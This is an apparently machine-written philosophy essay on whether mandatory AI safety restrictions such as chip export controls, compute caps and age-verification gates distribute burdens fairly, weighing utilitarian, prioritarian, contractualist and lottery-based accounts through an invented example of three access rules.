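# Fairness of Unequal Burdens from Mandatory AI Safety Restrictions

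## Mandatory limits on AI and the burdens they create

Governments limit who may use advanced artificial intelligence, where, and with how much computing power, to prevent harms such as cyberattacks, the design of weapons or damage to children. Such a limit is a mandatory restriction if a public authority imposes it and the people it affects cannot decline it. In the United States, the federal government started with hardware. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces a widening set of export controls on advanced chips back to October 2022. By 2026 the limits also covered chatbots and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Li (2026) noted in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly want a say in when such models are released and who may use them.

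A burden is what a person or group loses under a restriction, and burdens are unequal. A Malaysian company building a data centre may wait months for chips, and a New Yorker who will not prove her age to a chatbot company may lose functions she relied on, while many other people notice nothing.

### Regional limits, compute caps and identity gates

A regional access limit makes access depend on location. A current example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The stated reason is a high risk that chips sold in those countries will be diverted to buyers whom the United States wants to keep them from. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United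 States are exempt, provided that the government receives certain reports, so two data centres in Kuala Lumpur can face different rules because of who owns them.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power, or compute, that a developer, project or country may use or buy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on sales of the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval, but requires the exporter to certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. For example, if American customers have received 100,000 units of a chip, buyers in China and Macau may together receive at most 50,000, whatever they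 are willing to pay.

An identity gate requires people to prove their age, nationality, profession or another part of their identity before they get access. New York will have one from 1 January 2027, under a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), the text of the law, lists twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour. They range from plainly dangerous ones, such as producing output that facilitates suicide, to ordinary features of a general assistant, such as stating a personal opinion or using details about a person's health that the chatbot learned more than twelve hours earlier. A company must check that a user in New York is an adult before offering any of the twelve. Clicking a box that reads "I am over 18" does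 not count, although a user's word that he is a minor does. Companies must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must either work without government identification or leave the user anonymous to the company. The law does not cover customer-service bots or companies' internal tools.

California instead lets each company choose how to comply. Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. The second option avoids individual checks but restricts all users a little.

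Export controls on chips are only partly safety rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited preserving American technological superiority as a reason for its January rule, and several of that rule's conditions protect American chip buyers from delays. But the dangers the Bureau cites for the November rule include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which are standard AI safety concerns, and a strict limit on dangerous AI development would probably use the same tools. The controls are therefore the best available record of how such limits affect the people under them, although part of a loss under an export rule may serve someone else's commercial advantage rather than safety.

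### Mandates, company policies and government pressure

Companies also restrict access without being ordered to. When Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, it offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public and kept Claude Mythos 5 mostly for organisations it had vetted, according to the German broadcaster DW. An organisation that failed the vetting suffered a real loss, but it could still go to a competitor, and Anthropic claimed only a seller's right to choose its customers.

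A mandate differs in two respects. The first is that nobody can opt out of it. A state binds every supplier within its reach at once, and export controls extend that reach far. Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule applies to covered American chips even after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own product, and to later changes in how a data centre uses them, whether or not the present holder took part in the original sale. So a Singaporean cloud company cannot avoid the rule by buying from a reseller.

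The second difference is that a government claims to act for the public, while a company that turns a customer away need only say that it prefers not to sell. The US Commerce Department made such a claim when it announced, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the November rule would keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. Whoever takes something from a person in the name of the public owes that person a justification, including a reason why the loss falls on him and not on his neighbour. This justification is harder to give when the person is a foreigner, because the public in question does not include him.

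The line between company policy and law is not always sharp. If three or four companies sell all the frontier models and each adopts the same policy, a customer they all refuse is about as stuck as under a statute. The second difference remains, since the companies have not claimed to speak for anyone, and the customer's grievance is closer to one about market power.

Choices that a company makes under government pressure fall between the two. Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that the White House pushed for limits on the two companies' latest models in June 2026, and that critics objected at once. A company in that position can formally refuse, but the same government grants export licences and signs large contracts. A sensible way to classify such a case is by how much the company would have lost by refusing. The greater the loss, the more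 the limit resembles a mandate. For the user who loses access, pressure can be worse than an open order, because she sees a change in a company's terms and there may be no published rule that she could read or challenge in court.

Even a formal order can leave it unclear who is responsible for a burden. When the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) presents this as the only sure way to comply, but CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. American customers therefore lost access because of an order that did not mention them. It seems right to hold the government responsible for their loss as long as Anthropic had no workable way to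 sort its users by nationality, and to hold Anthropic responsible from the moment it had one.

A mandate also does not guarantee that the people it binds can comment before it takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the January rule without advance notice or a comment period, as the export-control statute permits. The November rule allowed sixty days for comments, starting the day it took effect.

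### Four ways in which a burden becomes unequal

A rule creates a disparate burden when one group loses more under it than others do, whether or not the rule names that group. Such a burden can arise in four ways, which call for different remedies.

The plainest way a rule can create unequal burdens is by naming a group. A rule that by its own terms applies to some groups and not to others is a selective restriction. The November rule is one, because it lists five countries whose buyers need a licence. A rule can also relieve a named group of a burden. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from two restrictive country groups to a favoured one, while the countries left in the restrictive groups kept their burden.

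Other rules sort people by a threshold or a proxy, which is an easily checked trait that stands in for the risk the rule targets. The November rule uses the location of a company's headquarters. A data centre's chips need a licence if the centre will supply large amounts of compute to firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security is worried about the training and running of models for armies and intelligence services, and a firm's headquarters are only a rough guide to that. The rule restricts supply to a Chinese-owned company that models proteins, but misses an American-owned front for a hostile buyer until someone discovers it. It corrects for one such mismatch by exempting the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which the bureau considers less of a threat. The threshold for "large amounts" is 12 million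 units of a standard measure of chip performance, or roughly 570 of the strongest chips that the January rule lets into China.

The same rule can also burden people unequally because their circumstances differ. Lawyers call a rule facially neutral if its wording treats everyone alike, even if its effects do not. Suppose a state banned access to a powerful model over the internet but let people download a comparable one and run it themselves. A bank could continue on its own machines, while most university departments would have to stop. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) illustrate the cost in *Beyond Release*, which distinguishes a model that is available, because its developer has released it, from one that is accessible, because people have the hardware, money and skill to use it. Running the largest version of Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 on one's own premises took at least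 eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each in early 2025, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers and electricity. Companies own most of the hardware, and Solaiman and colleagues note that such gaps can put academia at a disadvantage.

Finally, enforcement can be less accurate for some people than for others. If software that guesses age from a face mistakes adults of one ethnic group for minors twice as often as adults of another, the first group will lose chatbot functions twice as often, even under a law that never mentions ethnicity. Penalties can make this worse. The attorney general of New York can seek up to $25,000 for each violation of the chatbot law, but the New York State Senate's text of the law contains no penalty for turning away an adult by mistake. A careful company will therefore refuse in doubtful cases, including when the user is an adult. Data-centre operators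 have a similar incentive, because the November rule requires them to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. They may turn away a Singaporean firm with a Chinese investor to avoid the paperwork.

Better tests reduce mistakes, and money or an alternative route can help people in poor circumstances. The government should replace a bad proxy if a better one exists at a tolerable cost. When a rule names a group, no technical repair can help, and the government has to defend choosing that group. Many actual rules combine several of these sources of unequal burden, so neutral wording or accurate checks alone don't show that a rule is fair.

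### What people lose, and who gains

Lost income is the easiest burden to see. Data centres that were already selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies when the November rule appeared have ninety days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster, quoting the rule, describe the alternative as "future export restrictions". Research losses are harder to measure, since nobody knows what a scientist without access would have found. In education, people disagree about how much a restriction takes away. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business lobby's memorandum against an earlier version of the chatbot bill, argued that the bill's prohibitions would cover educational and research tools that serve minors every day. The lobby's members sell such tools, so the claim should be treated with caution, but the breadth of the twelve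 categories gives it some support.

A technical clause in the New York law can also harm people's health in a way that is easy to miss. If an adult with diabetes has not passed the age check, a chatbot may no longer draw on the symptoms she described two days ago. She can type them in again each time, but the advice gets worse if she forgets one.

A rule meant to provide security can leave some people less secure. A hospital without access to a model that finds flaws in software must defend its systems with weaker tools, and attackers may not respect the restriction. People can also lose standing, which means being treated as an equal and not presumed to be a danger. In June, foreign employees of Anthropic lost access to models their own company had made. The five countries in the November rule are now officially described as places with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a buyer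 there keeps that label even if all his licences are approved. Money can make up for lost income but does much less for lost standing, so counting only dollars will understate some burdens.

The size of a loss depends on the baseline it is measured against. The January rule left Chinese buyers of the H200 better off than under the previous month's policy but worse off than in an open market. The burden of the November rule also depends on the baseline, because the rule imposed a new licence requirement on five countries and also repealed a worldwide one, which the previous administration had issued in January 2025 and nobody had ever enforced. A government that wants a burden to look small will pick the harsher baseline and a lobby will pick the milder one, so a comparison of burdens means little unless it states its baseline.

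The safety benefit of a limit does not necessarily go to the people it burdens. If a limit prevents a global catastrophe, it also saves the people it restricts. The November rule has a narrower aim, the security of the United States. Brazilian and Indonesian companies bear part of the burden, although they have no vote in American elections and their American competitors in the same cities are exempt. The New York law is meant to benefit minors. Three in four teenagers use AI companions, according to James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, whom the New York State Senate quotes in support of the bill. Minors also lose whatever was useful in the forbidden features, while adults must submit to a check that does nothing for their own safety.

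A burden can be just even when the benefit goes to others, as when people pay taxes for schools that their children do not attend. But such a restriction cannot be defended on the simplest ground, that those who bear it are better off with it than without it, so it needs another defence. This raises two questions, which need separate answers because a rule may do far more good than harm and still wrong the people it falls on. The first is when the good that a restriction does justifies a heavier burden for some than for others. The second is when the inequality becomes singling out, so that placing the burden on particular people wrongs them in a way that goes beyond the size of their loss.

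## Is it better to spread a burden or to concentrate it?

An invented example isolates the size of burdens from everything else. Suppose that 1,000 people use an AI model every week and that a government can meet a safety aim with any of three rules. Rule A takes one hour of access a week from everybody. Rule B takes 12 hours a week from the same 50 named people and none from the other 950. Rule C also takes 12 hours a week from 50 people, but a new lottery picks them each week. The three rules make everyone equally safe, and the 1,000 people are alike in every way that matters. Burdens are measured against the access people would have without any rule.

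| Rule | Who loses access | Total hours lost per week | Largest loss in a week | Expected loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| B | The same 50 | 600 | 12 hours | 12 hours for the 50, none for the rest |
| C | 50 picked by a weekly lottery | 600 | 12 hours | 0.6 hours (a 1 in 20 chance of losing 12) |

### Totals and priority

A utilitarian wants the greatest total benefit, which here means the smallest total loss. Measured in hours, rules B and C cause the same loss, 400 hours a week less than rule A. Rule B always burdens the same people, but that doesn't change the total.

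But hours are only a rough measure of harm. Someone who loses one hour can usually put off her least important task, while someone who loses 12 may miss a deadline. Suppose the harm of losing *h* hours in a week is *h* to the power *p*. If *p* is 1, every hour hurts equally, and if it is higher, later hours hurt more. Rule A does 1,000 × 1^*p* = 1,000 units of harm whatever *p* is, and rule B does 50 × 12^*p*. The two are equal when 12^*p* = 20, or *p* = ln 20 / ln 12, which is about 1.21. Above that point rule A does less harm. This threshold is low, since it is passed if losing twice as many hours is a little more than 2.3 times as bad. At *p* = 2, rule B does 7,200 units of harm, about seven times as much as rule A. But if the interruption itself does most of the harm, so that a person who loses one hour has already lost most of the day's work, *p* is below 1 and rule B's advantage is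 larger than at *p* = 1.

Rules B and C always tie on this measure because it treats each week separately, but over a year they distribute the losses differently. Each of the 50 loses 624 hours under rule B. Under rule C the average person loses about 31, and even the unluckiest of the 1,000 will probably lose little more than 100. If harm depends on the hours lost over the whole year, again with *p* = 2, rule C does about half as much harm as rule A, and rule B does seven times as much as rule A. So a utilitarian needs to know how long the effects of a loss last as well as how steeply harm rises.

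There is also a moral reason to prefer rule A, even if later hours hurt no more than earlier ones. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) explains the priority view, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Utilitarians also help the badly off first when they are easier to help, but prioritarians do so even when the badly off gain less. In the example everyone starts out equally well off, so the 50 become the worst off under rule B, and an hour taken from them counts for more than an hour taken from someone under rule A. Rule A takes 1,000 hours in total and rule B takes 600, so rule A is better if an hour taken from the 50 counts for more than 1.67 times as much on average. The priority view doesn't specify how much more it should count, and Parfit thought that we must use our judgement.

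Priority can favour rule B if the 1,000 people are not alike. If the 50 are rich and healthy and the other 950 are poor, an hour taken from a poor person matters more, and it may be better to take 12 hours from each of the rich. Parfit also distinguished people who are worse off at a particular time from people who are worse off in their lives as a whole, which matters when choosing between rules B and C. In any given week both rules leave 50 people worse off than the rest, but only rule B keeps the same people in that position for years.

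### Comparing complaints one by one

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, does not add up burdens across people. On this theory, an act is right if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon lets a person reject a principle only because of what it means for single individuals, including herself. In practice, one finds the strongest complaint against each option and picks the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

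Each of the 50 can complain that rule B takes 11 more hours of her time than rule A would. Each of the others can complain about one hour under rule A. So rule A wins, and it would still win if it took an hour from each of a million people. An example in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) shows the appeal of this method most clearly. One can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Nobody suffers the sum of the headaches, so nobody else has a complaint as strong as Ann's.

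Comparing complaints one by one looks worse when the losses are close. Suppose the choice were between taking 12 hours from each of the 50 and taking 11 hours from each of the other 950. The method protects the 50, so the total loss is 10,450 hours instead of 600. A contractualist can reply that losing 11 hours and losing 12 give people about equally strong complaints, and that the number of people on each side may then break the tie. Some contractualists accept this for rescues. If a lifeguard who can reach either one swimmer or five tosses a coin, as he would between one and one, any of the five can object that he is acting as if she were not there. But a utilitarian will point out that treating the complaints as equal ignores a difference of a whole hour per person.

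Another of Parfit's objections concerns relief. Suppose all 1,000 people are losing 12 hours a week, and the government can either free one of them completely or give everyone back one hour. The one person has 11 hours at stake and each of the others has one, so the individual comparison favours him over 999 people who are just as badly off. Parfit called this kind of conclusion "clearly false" in a parallel case about days of pain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. He thought people should be able to pool their complaints, and that complaints from people who are worse off should weigh more.

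Partial aggregation is a middle position. As Francis describes it in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), many somewhat less serious harms can together outweigh a serious one, but trivial harms never can. The choice between rules A and B then depends on whether losing one hour a week is trivial next to losing 12. It probably isn't, since losing a month's pay is not trivial next to losing a year's, and the ratio is the same. Someone who accepts partial aggregation can therefore still choose rule B to save the 400 hours, though not if the 50 people stood to lose their lives or livelihoods.

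### Before and after the draw

Contractualists disagree about rule C. Some judge rules ex post, by what each person ends up bearing. They point out that somebody will lose 12 hours every week under rule C, and that her complaint is as strong as any against rule B, so they choose rule A and rank B and C about equally. Others judge rules ex ante, by people's prospects beforehand, and weight each complaint by the probability of the loss. The strongest complaint is then about an expected loss of 0.6 hours under rule C, one hour under rule A and 12 hours under rule B, so they rank C first and B last.

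In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach. His main case, as Rüger presents it, concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. The third cures every child except 1,000 whose names the doctors already know. Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first and the first to the third. If Ann were the only patient, anyone who cared about her would choose for her the small risk of death over certain paralysis, and the same is true of every other child. If a child given the second vaccine dies, one can honestly tell her parents that the choice was in her best interest at the time, but nobody could say this to the parents of the 1,000 under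 the third. The first vaccine corresponds to rule A, the second to rule C and the third to rule B.

The ex post approach has trouble with everyday risks. If a careful driver kills a pedestrian, that pedestrian would have been better off under a ban on driving, and his complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Giving his complaint full weight would forbid driving and every other useful activity that is bound to kill someone in a large population.

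Rüger objects to Frick that the ex ante approach makes totals matter again, as rules A and C show. Under both rules everybody has the same prospects, so each person's expected loss is the total divided by 1,000, and the ex ante ranking of the two rules must match the utilitarian one. Both rankings switch to A once *p* passes 1.21, when each person would rather lose an hour for certain than run a 1 in 20 risk of losing 12. The size of the group also matters. If the lottery picked its 50 people from 500 instead of 1,000, each person's expected loss would be 1.2 hours and the ex ante approach would favor rule A, even though the most anyone could lose would still be 12 hours.

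Rüger illustrates the point with a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate boxes. One must let him shoot either at a single box, which kills the person inside, or at the other 25, which leaves those hostages with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If one can see that Zeta is in the single box, contractualists of both kinds save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the single box. Each then has an expected well-being of 9.62 on a scale of ten, against 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25. The ex ante contractualist therefore has to let one person die to protect 25 others from a minor harm, only because nobody can see who that person is.

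A government could exploit this by writing rule B's list of 50 names and keeping it sealed while people decide whether the rule is acceptable. As long as nobody knows who is on the list, everyone expects to lose 0.6 hours, and the ex ante complaint is no stronger than under rule C. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a solution, which is to discount complaints for objective risk but not for mere ignorance. Complaints would then be discounted if the lottery had yet to take place, but not if theaffected names were already on a sealed list. Mahtani raises another difficulty, about how to describe people, in *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle*. The first person on the sealed list is certain to lose 12 hours, yet she is also one of the 1,000 people who each expect to lose 0.6, so whether the rule is in everyone's interest beforehand depends on which description one uses.

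A good prospect also doesn't settle what others owe the losers afterwards. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice should receive compensation. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, therefore counts both the harm people suffer and the risk they live under. This seems right for rule C. A person whom the lottery picks three weeks in a row has a complaint even if the draw wasn't rigged, and giving her extra access in later weeks would address it without returning to rule A.

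The three rules take the safety benefit for granted, but ex ante contractualism can make the benefit itself hard to defend. In another of Frick's cases, one can rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on making the mine safer, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners. Making the mine safer should save two lives, but Frick would save Jones, who faces certain death and so has a far stronger complaint than anyone else. With 1,000 other miners, saving Jones would mean forgoing an expected 20 lives, and Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far and has to be supplemented by a concern for overall well-being. Restrictions on AI often likewise impose a certain loss on a few people to reduce risk by a tiny amount for a great many. If a restriction cut the risk of death by one in a million for a billion people, it would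 save about 1,000 lives, but a researcher who lost her career because of it would still have a stronger ex ante complaint than any of the billion.

### Lotteries and turns

The philosopher John Broome treats fairness as one consideration among several. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome thinks fairness concerns claims, which are duties owed to a particular person to give her some good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims must be treated equally. Rule A is perfectly fair by this standard. Rule B is unfair, since the 50 have the same claim to access as everyone else. Rule C lies in between, because its lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves them with unequal access. Piller points out that some critics misread Broome, who does not regard a chance of a good as a substitute for the good. The lottery is fair only in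 how it treats people, and a person who loses receives no share of anything.

Broome argued in *Kamm on fairness* (1998) that the greater good can override fairness. In his view, tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but one should save the five without tossing it. Someone who follows Broome might likewise accept rule C for the sake of the 400 hours. Rule B is much harder to accept, because it is less fair than rule C and saves no more hours.

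The lottery becomes more complicated if people's claims differ, for example if some of the 1,000 use the model in emergency medicine and others use it for games. Broome would weight the lottery so that people with stronger claims have a better chance of keeping access, but people with weaker claims still have some chance. Brad Hooker objects that if a medicine could save either one person's life or another person's little finger, giving the finger even a 1 in 1,000 chance seems wrong. Piller agrees that a weighted lottery is a bad idea when claims are very unequal, and argues that Broome's theory does not require one in such cases, but he defends weighted lotteries when claims are nearly equal. For rule C, this suggests exempting the doctors altogether and adjusting the odds slightly for people whose needs differ a little.

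Taking turns is better than a lottery in this example. If the 1,000 people take turns in groups of 50, each person loses 12 hours once every 20 weeks. The total stays at 600 hours a week, and after 20 weeks everyone has lost the same amount. Each person's prospects then match their outcome, so most of the dispute between the ex ante and ex post views disappears. Only someone who thinks that losing 12 hours at once is much worse than losing them one at a time still has a reason to choose rule A. But turns, like lotteries, work only if it doesn't matter which 50 people bear the burden. They don't help a government that believes certain buyers of chips will pass them on to a hostile army.

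### The levelling-down objection

Now add rule D, which takes 12 hours a week from all 1,000 people and makes nobody safer than the other rules do. Compared with rule B, it removes the inequality but makes 950 people worse off and does nothing for the other 50. This is levelling down, and anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems to have to say that rule D is an improvement in at least one way. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection and thought it had great force but was not decisive. The priority view avoids it because prioritarians care about how badly off people are rather than the gap between them. Parfit compares this to altitude, since people high up a mountain struggle to breathe whether or not anyone is below them.

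Rule A is not a case of levelling down, because some people gain from it. Moving from rule B to rule A takes an hour from each of 950 people but gives each of the 50 back 11 hours. One may still think the loss to the 950 is too great. Anthropic's general shutdown of two models in June 2026 comes closer to rule D, since American customers lost access and no foreigner got it back. A later section discusses the harder question of whether a general lockdown in the pandemic was levelling down.

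Some egalitarians, whom Parfit calls "deontic", hold only that certain kinds of unequal treatment are unjust, not that inequality is bad in itself. They can reply that the 50 have a claim to rise to the level of the 950 but no claim that the 950 should come down to theirs. Others accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. Larry Temkin believes that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, but that this is no reason to blind anybody, because equality is not the only thing that matters. Moderate egalitarians hold that when inequality makes nobody worse off, the extra benefits always outweigh it, so rule D could never be better than rule B overall. Parfit (2012) answered that it is still implausible that levelling down is an improvement in any respect, even one that other considerations outweigh.

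Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, traces the objection to the assumption that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. He thinks this assumption conflicts with other things people believe. For example, most of us would find it bad if the cruellest murderers had better lives than the kindest saints, even if it were bad for none of them. This is a serious reply, but it does little to help a government defend rule D, since Temkin himself gives equality only some weight, and rule D takes 11,400 more hours each week than rule B.

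### Is losing access a harm?

So far the baseline has been unrestricted access. A defender of a restriction may object that nobody was entitled to the model, so people who cannot use it have missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm. The distinction matters if harming people needs a stronger justification than failing to help them. Philosophers disagree about that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains.

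On the most common account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, so any restriction that deprives someone of useful access would harm her. But this account seems to count too much as harm. *Harm* discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him. The example suggests that a company does not harm someone by deciding not to sell her its model. It gives much less support to a government that blocks the sale, whose role is closer to the Joker's because it comes between a willing seller and a willing buyer, and does so by force rather than persuasion.

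Another possibility is to compare people with their own past. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a historical baseline, on which an event harms someone, roughly, if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On this account, a restriction harms a programmer who loses a model she has used for a year, but not a student in a country where the model was never on sale. That fits the common feeling that losing something is worse than never having had it. But it is an awkward way to measure burdens, because a government could avoid harming anyone by imposing its restriction the day before a model's release, and people who have never had access could not complain of harm however long the restriction lasted.

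They could still complain of unfairness. Broome's theory and the comparative justice that Parfit's deontic egalitarians care about both apply to benefits as much as to harms. If a government lets 950 people have something and refuses it to 50 others with an equal claim, it treats the 50 unfairly even if nobody had it before. The baseline may therefore affect how much justification a loss needs, but the inequality must still be justified.

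### Access as a civil right

Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, argue that selective restriction of access to AI "lacks moral justification". They mean restrictions caused by high prices, scarce energy and congested networks. They appeal to equal opportunity and to the public origin of the knowledge in AI models, and either argument might also apply to safety rules.

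The argument from opportunity is that people increasingly need AI for education, work and public services, so unequal access means unequal chances in life. Those who can pay for the best systems gain abilities that others spent years acquiring. If this is right, losing access is worse when one's competitors keep theirs. Under rule A the 1,000 people stay level with one another, while under rule B the 50 lose 12 hours each and also fall behind. This is a good reason to think rule B does more harm than its 600 hours suggest. An hour lost under rule B only has to be 1.67 times as bad as one lost under rule A for rule A to be the better rule. But rule D would also satisfy equal opportunity, so equal opportunity cannot be all that matters.

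The other argument is that models learn from texts, research and art that the public produced over centuries, so restricting what they can do privatises a public good. Crowcroft and colleagues compare models to public libraries, which are open to everyone. This supports a claim to a share of the benefits, but not to every use. Taxpayers, for example, fund virology laboratories but have no right to handle the viruses. The argument has some force against restrictions by country, because Brazilians and Indonesians also wrote texts that the models learned from, and their claim to a share does not depend on American citizenship.

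Crowcroft and colleagues themselves want thresholds on energy use, because uncontrolled growth in AI could damage the living conditions of future generations. If that danger can justify limiting access, the danger of a catastrophe can too. They also mention several standards for sharing out access, including max-min and proportional fairness, two terms from network engineering. These two standards can favour different rules in the example. Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, which favours rule A. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's shares. If everyone starts with 20 hours a week, that sum is 2,950 under rule B and 2,944 under rule A, which slightly favours B, the selective rule. If everyone starts with 15 hours, proportional fairness favours rule A.

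The paper's conclusion is convincing for restrictions by wealth, since a person who cannot pay is no more dangerous than one who can. For safety rules, its arguments support only a presumption that a government can overcome by showing what the selection achieves. A government can defend a fixed list only if it matters who is on it, so Rule B fails even this weaker test as long as the 1,000 people are alike. A lottery or a system of turns would save the same 400 hours without putting the whole burden on 50 people permanently.

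### Same losses, different wrongs

Criminals have broken into the accounts of 50 people, who lose 12 hours of access a week while the company secures the accounts. In a neighbouring country, the government takes 12 hours of access a week from 50 people because they belong to a religious minority that it distrusts. If both restrictions make the public equally safe, then utilitarian totals, the priority view and a comparison of complaints based only on hours all give the same result for both. Yet the second restriction wrongs the people under it, and the first probably does not.

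Some of the theories can account for this difference. Parfit's deontic egalitarian thinks that injustice lies in how a state of affairs came about, not in the state itself. Scanlon's theory lets a person object to a principle for giving weight to a distinction that should not count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a racist principle as an example. But someone who objects in this way still has to explain which distinctions should not count, and comparing gains and losses does not answer that question.

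Two lotteries with the same odds can differ in whether they give the loser a good reason to accept the result. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2021) compares a coin toss with a procedure that gives a scarce good to whichever of two 50-year-olds drew the lower number in a university admissions lottery decades ago. Nobody remembers the numbers, so each has an even chance as far as anyone knows. After the coin toss, one can truthfully tell the loser that he could easily have won. After the other procedure, this is unconvincing, because with a lower number he would have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person. Spiekermann concludes that equal chances are not enough, and that the loser should also get a good reason to accept the result. The people with the hacked accounts can get such a reason, but the members of the religious minority cannot,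 even if the government took one hour from them instead of 12.

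## What makes a rule single people out

Philosophers and judges have proposed six main criteria for telling when a rule wrongs the people it burdens, beyond the loss itself. A ban that takes AI models away from a harmless religious minority wrongs them by all six criteria, so that case can't show which one is right. Most of the criteria come from work on discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a neutral definition, on which discriminating against someone means disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. An age limit on chatbots discriminates in this sense, whether or not it wrongs anyone.

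### Aiming at the people who lose

According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing an end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a city so that civilian deaths will frighten the government into surrender. The other bombs a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Many people think only the second pilot may go ahead.

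Suppose a country wants its neighbour to sign a treaty on AI, and cuts the neighbour's hospitals off from medical models so that angry patients will put pressure on their government. The patients' loss is then a means of getting the treaty signed. Suppose instead that the country only stops shipments of chips that the neighbour's army could use, and some hospitals have to wait longer for their chips as a result. That delay is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the hospitals found another supplier.

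A defender of the first policy could reply that the country only needs the patients to look as if they are suffering. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point about the bomber, who only needs the civilians to appear dead until the surrender. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine to meet such objections. His version applies when an agent deliberately involves people in his plan in a way that serves his purpose and harms them, whether or not he wants the harm itself. Because the agent presumes that these people are available for his purposes, his act needs a stronger justification than one that causes equal harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that Quinn did not think such acts are always wrong.

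This version covers too much. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives the example of jury duty. A court that summons a juror involves her deliberately and restricts her liberty, but doesn't wrong her. The same would be true of a law that made experienced security engineers spend a week each year testing frontier models for dangerous flaws. Quinn answered that a bad aim makes an act worse only if the act would violate someone's rights anyway. McMahan replies with the case of a man who sends his rich uncle into a storm to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him, and it does. Asking someone to close car windows violates no right, but the nephew's hope changes our view of the act entirely. An official who adds an ordinary form to a licensing procedure, hoping the paperwork will ruin one company he dislikes, is in the nephew's position.

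Aims are also hard to establish. Experiments by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Opponents of a chip rule may therefore think a burden is intended when supporters consider it a side effect. Courts have had to develop their own tests of intent. A government can also be at fault for harm it didn't aim to cause. Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. If two more licensing officers could spare the hospitals a year's wait, a government that doesn't hire them treats the hospitals badly, even though it never wanted the delay.

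### Traits that have nothing to do with the risk

A state could refuse to employ people with blue eyes and apply that rule consistently. *Equal Protection of the Laws* uses this example to show that equal application is not enough. The obvious objection is that eye colour has nothing to do with the job. Similarly, the trait used in a safety restriction must correlate with the risk.

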